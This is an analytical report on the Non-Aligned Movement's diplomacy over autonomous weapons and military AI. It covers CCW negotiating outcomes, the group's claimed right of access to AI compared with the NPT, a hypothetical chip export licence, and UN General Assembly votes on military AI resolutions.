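India got more time inside the CCW with no commitment to a treaty, which was most of what it had asked for. South Africa kept its preferred forum but did not get the negotiating mandate it wanted. Sri Lanka got a time limit, but the consensus rule produced the kind of outcome it had warned about. A diplomat from a country that supports new law told Reuters that the result was "disappointing but could have been much worse", which seems fair, since the mandate could have lapsed.

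Supporters of a treaty have not used the option of a dedicated conference under Article 8 of the Convention. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) had reminded governments that they had a procedural alternative if consensus failed, and in September Palestine named this one. Article 8 obliges the UN to convene a conference on a new protocol, and to invite all states, if a majority of the parties agree. Sixty-five parties would be enough, and 70 had already backed negotiations on the GGE's text.

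This route is particularly attractive to NAM because its 55 members outside the CCW could take part fully. But supporting negotiations in a speech is easier than forcing a conference on Russia and the United States. Article 8 also requires states to adopt a new protocol the same way they adopted the Convention, which was by consensus in 1980, so an opponent could argue that it still had a veto.

### Whether group statements hide too much

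Group statements can conceal serious disagreement, as India's case shows. When Uganda, speaking for the group, cited an urgent need for a treaty in November 2024, it did not mention that India, one of the group's strongest military powers, had voted against a much milder resolution eleven months earlier. A diplomat who took the statement at face value would have expected 66 parties to push for a treaty, and would have been unprepared for India's request for more deliberation and perhaps for Singapore's caution.

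The usual defence of the group is that small delegations need someone to speak for them, and participation figures support this. According to the list of participants for the CCW's 2025 annual Meeting of the High Contracting Parties, 34 of the 66 parties that belong to NAM took part, compared with 51 of the 62 others. Automated Decision Research recorded only six NAM members among the most active delegations at the GGE's March 2026 session: Pakistan, India, Cuba, Singapore, Colombia and Panama. Without a group statement, a ministry with one disarmament officer might have no voice in these talks. By repeating its demand for a treaty every year, the group also made it harder for others to treat a voluntary code as the natural end of the process.

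This defence is stronger for 2022 than for 2026. NAM submitted no working paper to the 2025 annual meeting or to the GGE's final sessions, made no joint statement in the two September debates on what should come next, and found no president for the conference. Other groups, chiefly Brazil's coalition and the African Group, kept the treaty on the agenda in those months, and many of their members also belonged to NAM.

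A small delegation can also be heard without NAM. Lesotho, Malawi and Sierra Leone signed Brazil's statement in 2025, which takes far less work than writing a speech. Other governments can also see from a list of signatories who agrees. NAM could answer most of the complaint by printing such a list under its own papers. The list would probably have fewer than 66 names, and some members would dislike having to choose, but a treaty's supporters would know whom they still had to persuade.

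## Artificial intelligence: equal participation, access and capacity

The Movement speaks about artificial intelligence for all 121 of its members, which it does not do when it calls for a treaty on autonomous weapons. Uganda set out the position in paragraph 66 of the statement it delivered for the Non-Aligned Movement at the First Committee on 8 October 2025. The subject is military AI in general. This includes software that helps commanders make decisions and systems for border security or counter-piracy, to take examples from UNODA's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*. The group makes three demands:

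1. All states should deal with military AI within the UN, "on equal footing".
2. No measure should undermine "equitable access" to AI or the "inalienable right" to benefit from its peaceful uses.
3. States should share training, technical help, equipment and knowledge, so that the gap between developed and developing countries narrows.

The group also reminds states to comply with international law. It doesn't ask for a treaty on military AI or name a use it wants to ban. Two of its three demands concern peaceful AI, so paragraph 66 is better read as a claim about development than as an arms control proposal.

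### What equal footing would take

The first demand rules out the CCW, because nearly half of the Movement's members are outside it. It also rules out the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which the group calls the "sole multilateral negotiating body on disarmament" but which has only 65 members. That leaves the First Committee, the UN Disarmament Commission or a new body open to all states. The General Assembly took up military AI only in 2024. Before that, several smaller groups of states discussed it outside the UN, according to UNODA's page.

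Admission to the talks would not be enough to make states equal participants. In the same statement, the group complains that UNODA employs too few people from NAM countries, and it wants a fair geographical balance in expert groups. Equal participation also depends partly on capacity, because a small delegation would need travel money and at least one official who understands the technology well enough to question a larger state's draft.

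In paragraph 18 the group points to the Disarmament Commission, an advisory body to which every UN member belongs. The Commission put emerging technologies on its agenda for 2024–2026, but other bodies were already discussing them. UNIDIR (2024), the UN's disarmament research institute, lists talks on autonomous weapons, cybersecurity and outer space, as well as discussions under the chemical and biological weapons treaties. The group therefore wants a common understanding "without creating a duplicative track". Delegations also worried about duplication, according to the chair's summary for the UN Disarmament Commission (2024). In 2025 they heard briefings on the other processes and held a "brainstorming exercise" (UN Disarmament Commission, 2025).

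Uganda told the First Committee that NAM had contributed a working paper to the Commission's first two sessions. The NAM paper that UNODA lists for 2024 is about nuclear disarmament, not AI, and went to the Commission's other working group.

### Where the "inalienable right" comes from

Less than two years before Uganda's speech, the leaders of the Non-Aligned Movement had taken a more modest position. In paragraph 1201 of their January 2024 summit document, they recognised that AI "has the potential" to speed up progress towards the UN's development goals if people design and use it responsibly. They wanted governments to regulate it in line with national policies and relevant international frameworks. They did not claim a right to AI in that paragraph, which is in the chapter on information technology. Elsewhere in the chapter, they objected to states with "monopoly and dominance" using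 their position to hold back the technological development of others.

Foreign ministers met in Kampala a week after the speech. The Non-Aligned Movement's nine-page *Kampala Declaration* (2025) doesn't mention AI, though in it the ministers ask for technology "on favorable terms". *Pakistan Participates in the 19th Mid-Term Ministerial Meeting of the Non-Aligned Movement* (2025), from Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, reports that they also adopted a longer outcome document there. The declaration's omission of AI is therefore weak evidence that they didn't care about the subject.

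The word "inalienable" most likely comes from nuclear diplomacy. Article IV of the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognises an "inalienable right" of all parties to develop and use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes without discrimination. Parties also undertake to help one another through the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information. The group claims the nuclear right for "each State" in paragraph 32 of the 2025 statement. The NPT parties in the Non-Aligned Movement (2026) repeated this claim the following April, along with the call for the "fullest possible exchange". Paragraph 66 has the same structure, with a right to peaceful use followed by a call on others to supply the means.

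A right to AI could also be based on the right to development, which the ministers in Kampala also called inalienable. If access to AI is part of that right, a country does not have to accept inspections in return for it. But the ministers also urged the General Assembly to adopt a binding covenant on the right to development, so they evidently thought the existing commitments were not enough. A right to AI derived from those commitments would be no stronger than they are.

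The UN Secretary-General also wants to protect access, and warns in his 2024 report on science and technology that measures against weaponised technology should not cut the global South off from technology's benefits. He presents this as good policy, however, while the Movement presents it as a right that other states must respect.

### The duties that come with the nuclear right

Article IV of the NPT requires parties to use nuclear energy in conformity with Articles I and II, which forbid nuclear-armed parties to hand over nuclear weapons and forbid the other parties to acquire them. Article III obliges the parties without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards. Each government declares its nuclear material, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check the declaration with measurements, seals and cameras.

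In April 2026 the group called safeguards and adherence to the NPT "conditions for any cooperation in the nuclear area" with states outside the treaty. That position affects three members of the Movement that never joined the treaty: India, Pakistan and South Sudan. The group proposes no matching duties for AI. A government would not have to declare anything, admit inspectors or promise to keep civilian systems out of its army. The reminder about international law does not replace such duties, because nobody would check compliance.

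The Biological Weapons Convention is a closer parallel to a right of access to AI than the NPT is. Like the NPT, it protects peaceful exchanges of equipment and knowledge, but it has no inspectors. In the 2025 statement, the NAM members that belong to the convention say that the lack of a verification system "continues to pose a challenge" to its effectiveness, and they want a binding protocol to create one. By the same reasoning, a right of access to AI would also need a verification system.

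A defender of paragraph 66 could reply that inspections suit uranium because it is scarce and measurable. A trained AI model is a file, and an inspector who finds it in a hospital cannot rule out a copy at an air base. A duty that nobody can verify would mainly burden honest governments. This argument is good for software but weaker for hardware. Only a handful of manufacturers make advanced chips, and large numbers of them need a building and a power supply that are hard to hide, so a bargain on the nuclear model is at least conceivable for chips.

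### A shipment of chips

Suppose a country wants to buy 5,000 advanced chips for its public hospitals, which will use them to train software that finds tumours in scans. The same chips could train software that finds vehicles in drone footage. The exporting government worries that some of the chips will end up with the buying country's army.

The exporter could refuse the sale, but that would be hard to reconcile with "equitable access", especially if it sold the same chips to a richer ally with a larger army. In paragraph 36, the group objects to "undue restrictions" on nuclear exports and to the use of security as a "pretext". "Undue" implies that some restrictions are justified, but the group doesn't specify which.

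The exporter could instead sell the chips without conditions, which would satisfy paragraph 66 but leave nothing to stop the army from taking them. Even if the army openly wanted the chips, the group might consider a refusal unjustified. In paragraph 51, it affirms a sovereign right to acquire conventional arms and their "parts, components", and opposes undue restrictions on arms transfers. A chip inside a drone is arguably a component. Together, the two paragraphs leave an exporter little ground for refusing a sale for either civilian or military use. They are the best evidence for critics who fear that access language can shield military programmes.

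A third option is a licence with conditions. The buyer would register the chips, keep them in a named data centre and let outside inspectors count them. In return, the exporter would guarantee supply and spare parts for a fixed period. The inspectors would notice if chips disappeared, but not if technicians used them to train a military model. To detect that, they would need records of what the chips had computed, which might expose patient data or commercial secrets. Still, the hospitals would get their software and the exporter would have some assurance. The arrangement could also meet the group's demand for a "non-discriminatory" framework if the exporter imposed the same conditions on its allies.

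The hospitals might also rent computing time in a data centre abroad. They would not need to import chips, but the provider could cut them off during a diplomatic dispute. A government that has been under sanctions has good reason to want its own machines, and the group does ask for "equipment".

### Training, knowledge and money

Training is the easiest part of the third demand to deliver. In 2022 states agreed on a UN fellowship programme to help governments control small arms, and in 2024 they added a voluntary fund. A similar programme for AI could train military lawyers to review a targeting system, or officials to write a purchase contract that includes testing. But in October 2025, more than three years after the 2022 agreement, the group was still asking the UN to speed up the small-arms fellowships.

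Knowledge is harder to transfer because private companies own much of it. A government can pay for licences or university exchanges, but it usually cannot order a company to give away a chip design. The group names no donor, sum or responsible body in paragraph 66.

One possible source of money is in paragraph 7, where the group "implores" developed countries to redirect military spending to development, singling out spending on weapons of mass destruction and on the "non-peaceful application of emerging technologies". It proposes no mechanism for this either. The group also urges all states to spend less on their armed forces. That includes its members India and Saudi Arabia, which are among the world's largest military spenders, but members can cite paragraph 51 to justify continuing to buy arms.

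### AI in nuclear command

The group is more specific about nuclear weapons. In paragraph 15 of the 2025 statement, it expressed "grave concerns" about any attempt to integrate AI into nuclear command, control or communications, the systems through which leaders receive warning of an attack and order a launch. A false alarm could leave a president minutes to decide whether to launch. In April 2026, the group added that humans must keep "full and effective" control of nuclear weapons until states eliminate them.

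The later wording is clearer about what the group wants but covers fewer states. It refers to integration "by nuclear weapon states", which under the NPT means only the United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom. That leaves out India, Pakistan and North Korea, which are NAM members and have nuclear weapons.

In December 2025 the General Assembly adopted a resolution on the same danger by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. It demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. Unlike the group's statement two months earlier, it did not treat integrating AI as the problem in itself. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the nine opponents, which include four nuclear-weapon states under the NPT and three NAM members (Burundi, the Central African Republic and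 North Korea).

### How members voted on military AI

None of the seven draft resolutions that the Movement presented in 2025 concerned AI or autonomous weapons. They dealt with older causes, such as the Indian Ocean as a zone of peace and environmental rules in disarmament agreements. The Netherlands and South Korea wrote the main resolution on military AI. They introduced it in 2024 and brought it back in 2025, according to a United Nations transcript of the Dutch delegate's remarks to the First Committee.

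Many NAM members nevertheless supported it. The 2024 figures below are from the First Committee, as reported by the United Nations, and the 2025 figures are from the full General Assembly.

| Resolution | For–against–abstaining | NAM members against | NAM members abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military AI, 2024 | 165–2–6 | North Korea | Belarus, Ethiopia, Iran, Nicaragua, Saudi Arabia, Syria |
| Military AI, 2025 | 167–5–5 | Burundi, North Korea | Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua, Saudi Arabia |
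| Autonomous weapons, 2025 | 164–6–7 | Belarus, Burundi, North Korea | Iran, Nicaragua, Saudi Arabia |

At least 93 of the Movement's 120 voting members supported the military AI text in 2024, and at least 98 did in 2025, even if every absent state belonged to the Movement. The United States did not oppose the text in 2024, but Klare (2025) notes in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that it joined Russia in 2025 in opposing both this text and the one on nuclear command.

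The resolution partly meets the group's first demand. According to a later United Nations document, states resolved in 2024 to bridge the divides between countries on responsible military AI, and the Secretary-General then collected governments' views in a report. The 2025 text set up informal exchanges in Geneva to discuss that report. Every state could contribute, but none has to change how its armed forces use AI.

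In November 2026 the UN's Second Committee, which handles economic questions, approved a Russian draft affirming the UN's role in discussing non-military AI. The vote was 79 to 57, with 47 abstentions. The United States and the European Union objected, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The Russian envoy argued that AI must not be a monopoly of chosen states or companies and that developing countries need more access, according to Алешин's *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН принял предложенную Россией резолюцию по ИИ* (2026), published on the Russian state site Vesti.

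That is close to the Movement's argument, yet at least 41 of its 120 voting members did not vote for the draft. Some may have distrusted its sponsor, and others may have seen little need for the draft because the UN already had a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, open to all 193 members, which first met in Geneva in July. Uganda asked there for "equal partnership" in making the rules, according to its Ministry of ICT's *Uganda Champions Inclusive Global AI Governance at UN Dialogue* (2026).

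### Slow rules, or rules made by a few

The usual objection to talks among all states is that they take too long. AI systems can change substantially within months, while the Conference on Disarmament has not produced a treaty since the 1990s. UN talks on cybersecurity did better, but the working group that met from 2021 to 2025 ended with a consensus report and a permanent forum for more discussion, not binding rules.

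The group answers in paragraph 68 that the UN's disarmament bodies have produced "landmark treaties" and that some states now lack the political will. This has some merit, since the United States and Russia voted against even informal exchanges on military AI. But in the Kampala Declaration the ministers asked for consensus on any binding rules for the security of information technology. If they want the same for AI, they will be defending a procedure that lets any unwilling state block an agreement.

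The group's complaint about legitimacy is a stronger reply. In paragraph 49 it cautions the Security Council against making laws for all UN members, and wants the General Assembly to take every state's views into account. The NPT shows why this matters to developing countries. It recognises as nuclear-weapon states only those that had tested a device before 1967, and every other state that joined had to give up the option of having nuclear weapons. A pact among the leading AI powers could likewise let them keep their largest data centres while denying chips to newcomers.

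This is a good reason to reject rules that a few states impose on others, but not to reject limits that those few accept for themselves. If the nuclear powers agreed among themselves to keep AI out of launch decisions, no developing country would lose access to anything. Work that starts in a small group can also move to the UN later. The Netherlands and South Korea hosted summits on military AI outside the UN before taking the subject to the General Assembly, where most of the Movement voted for their text.
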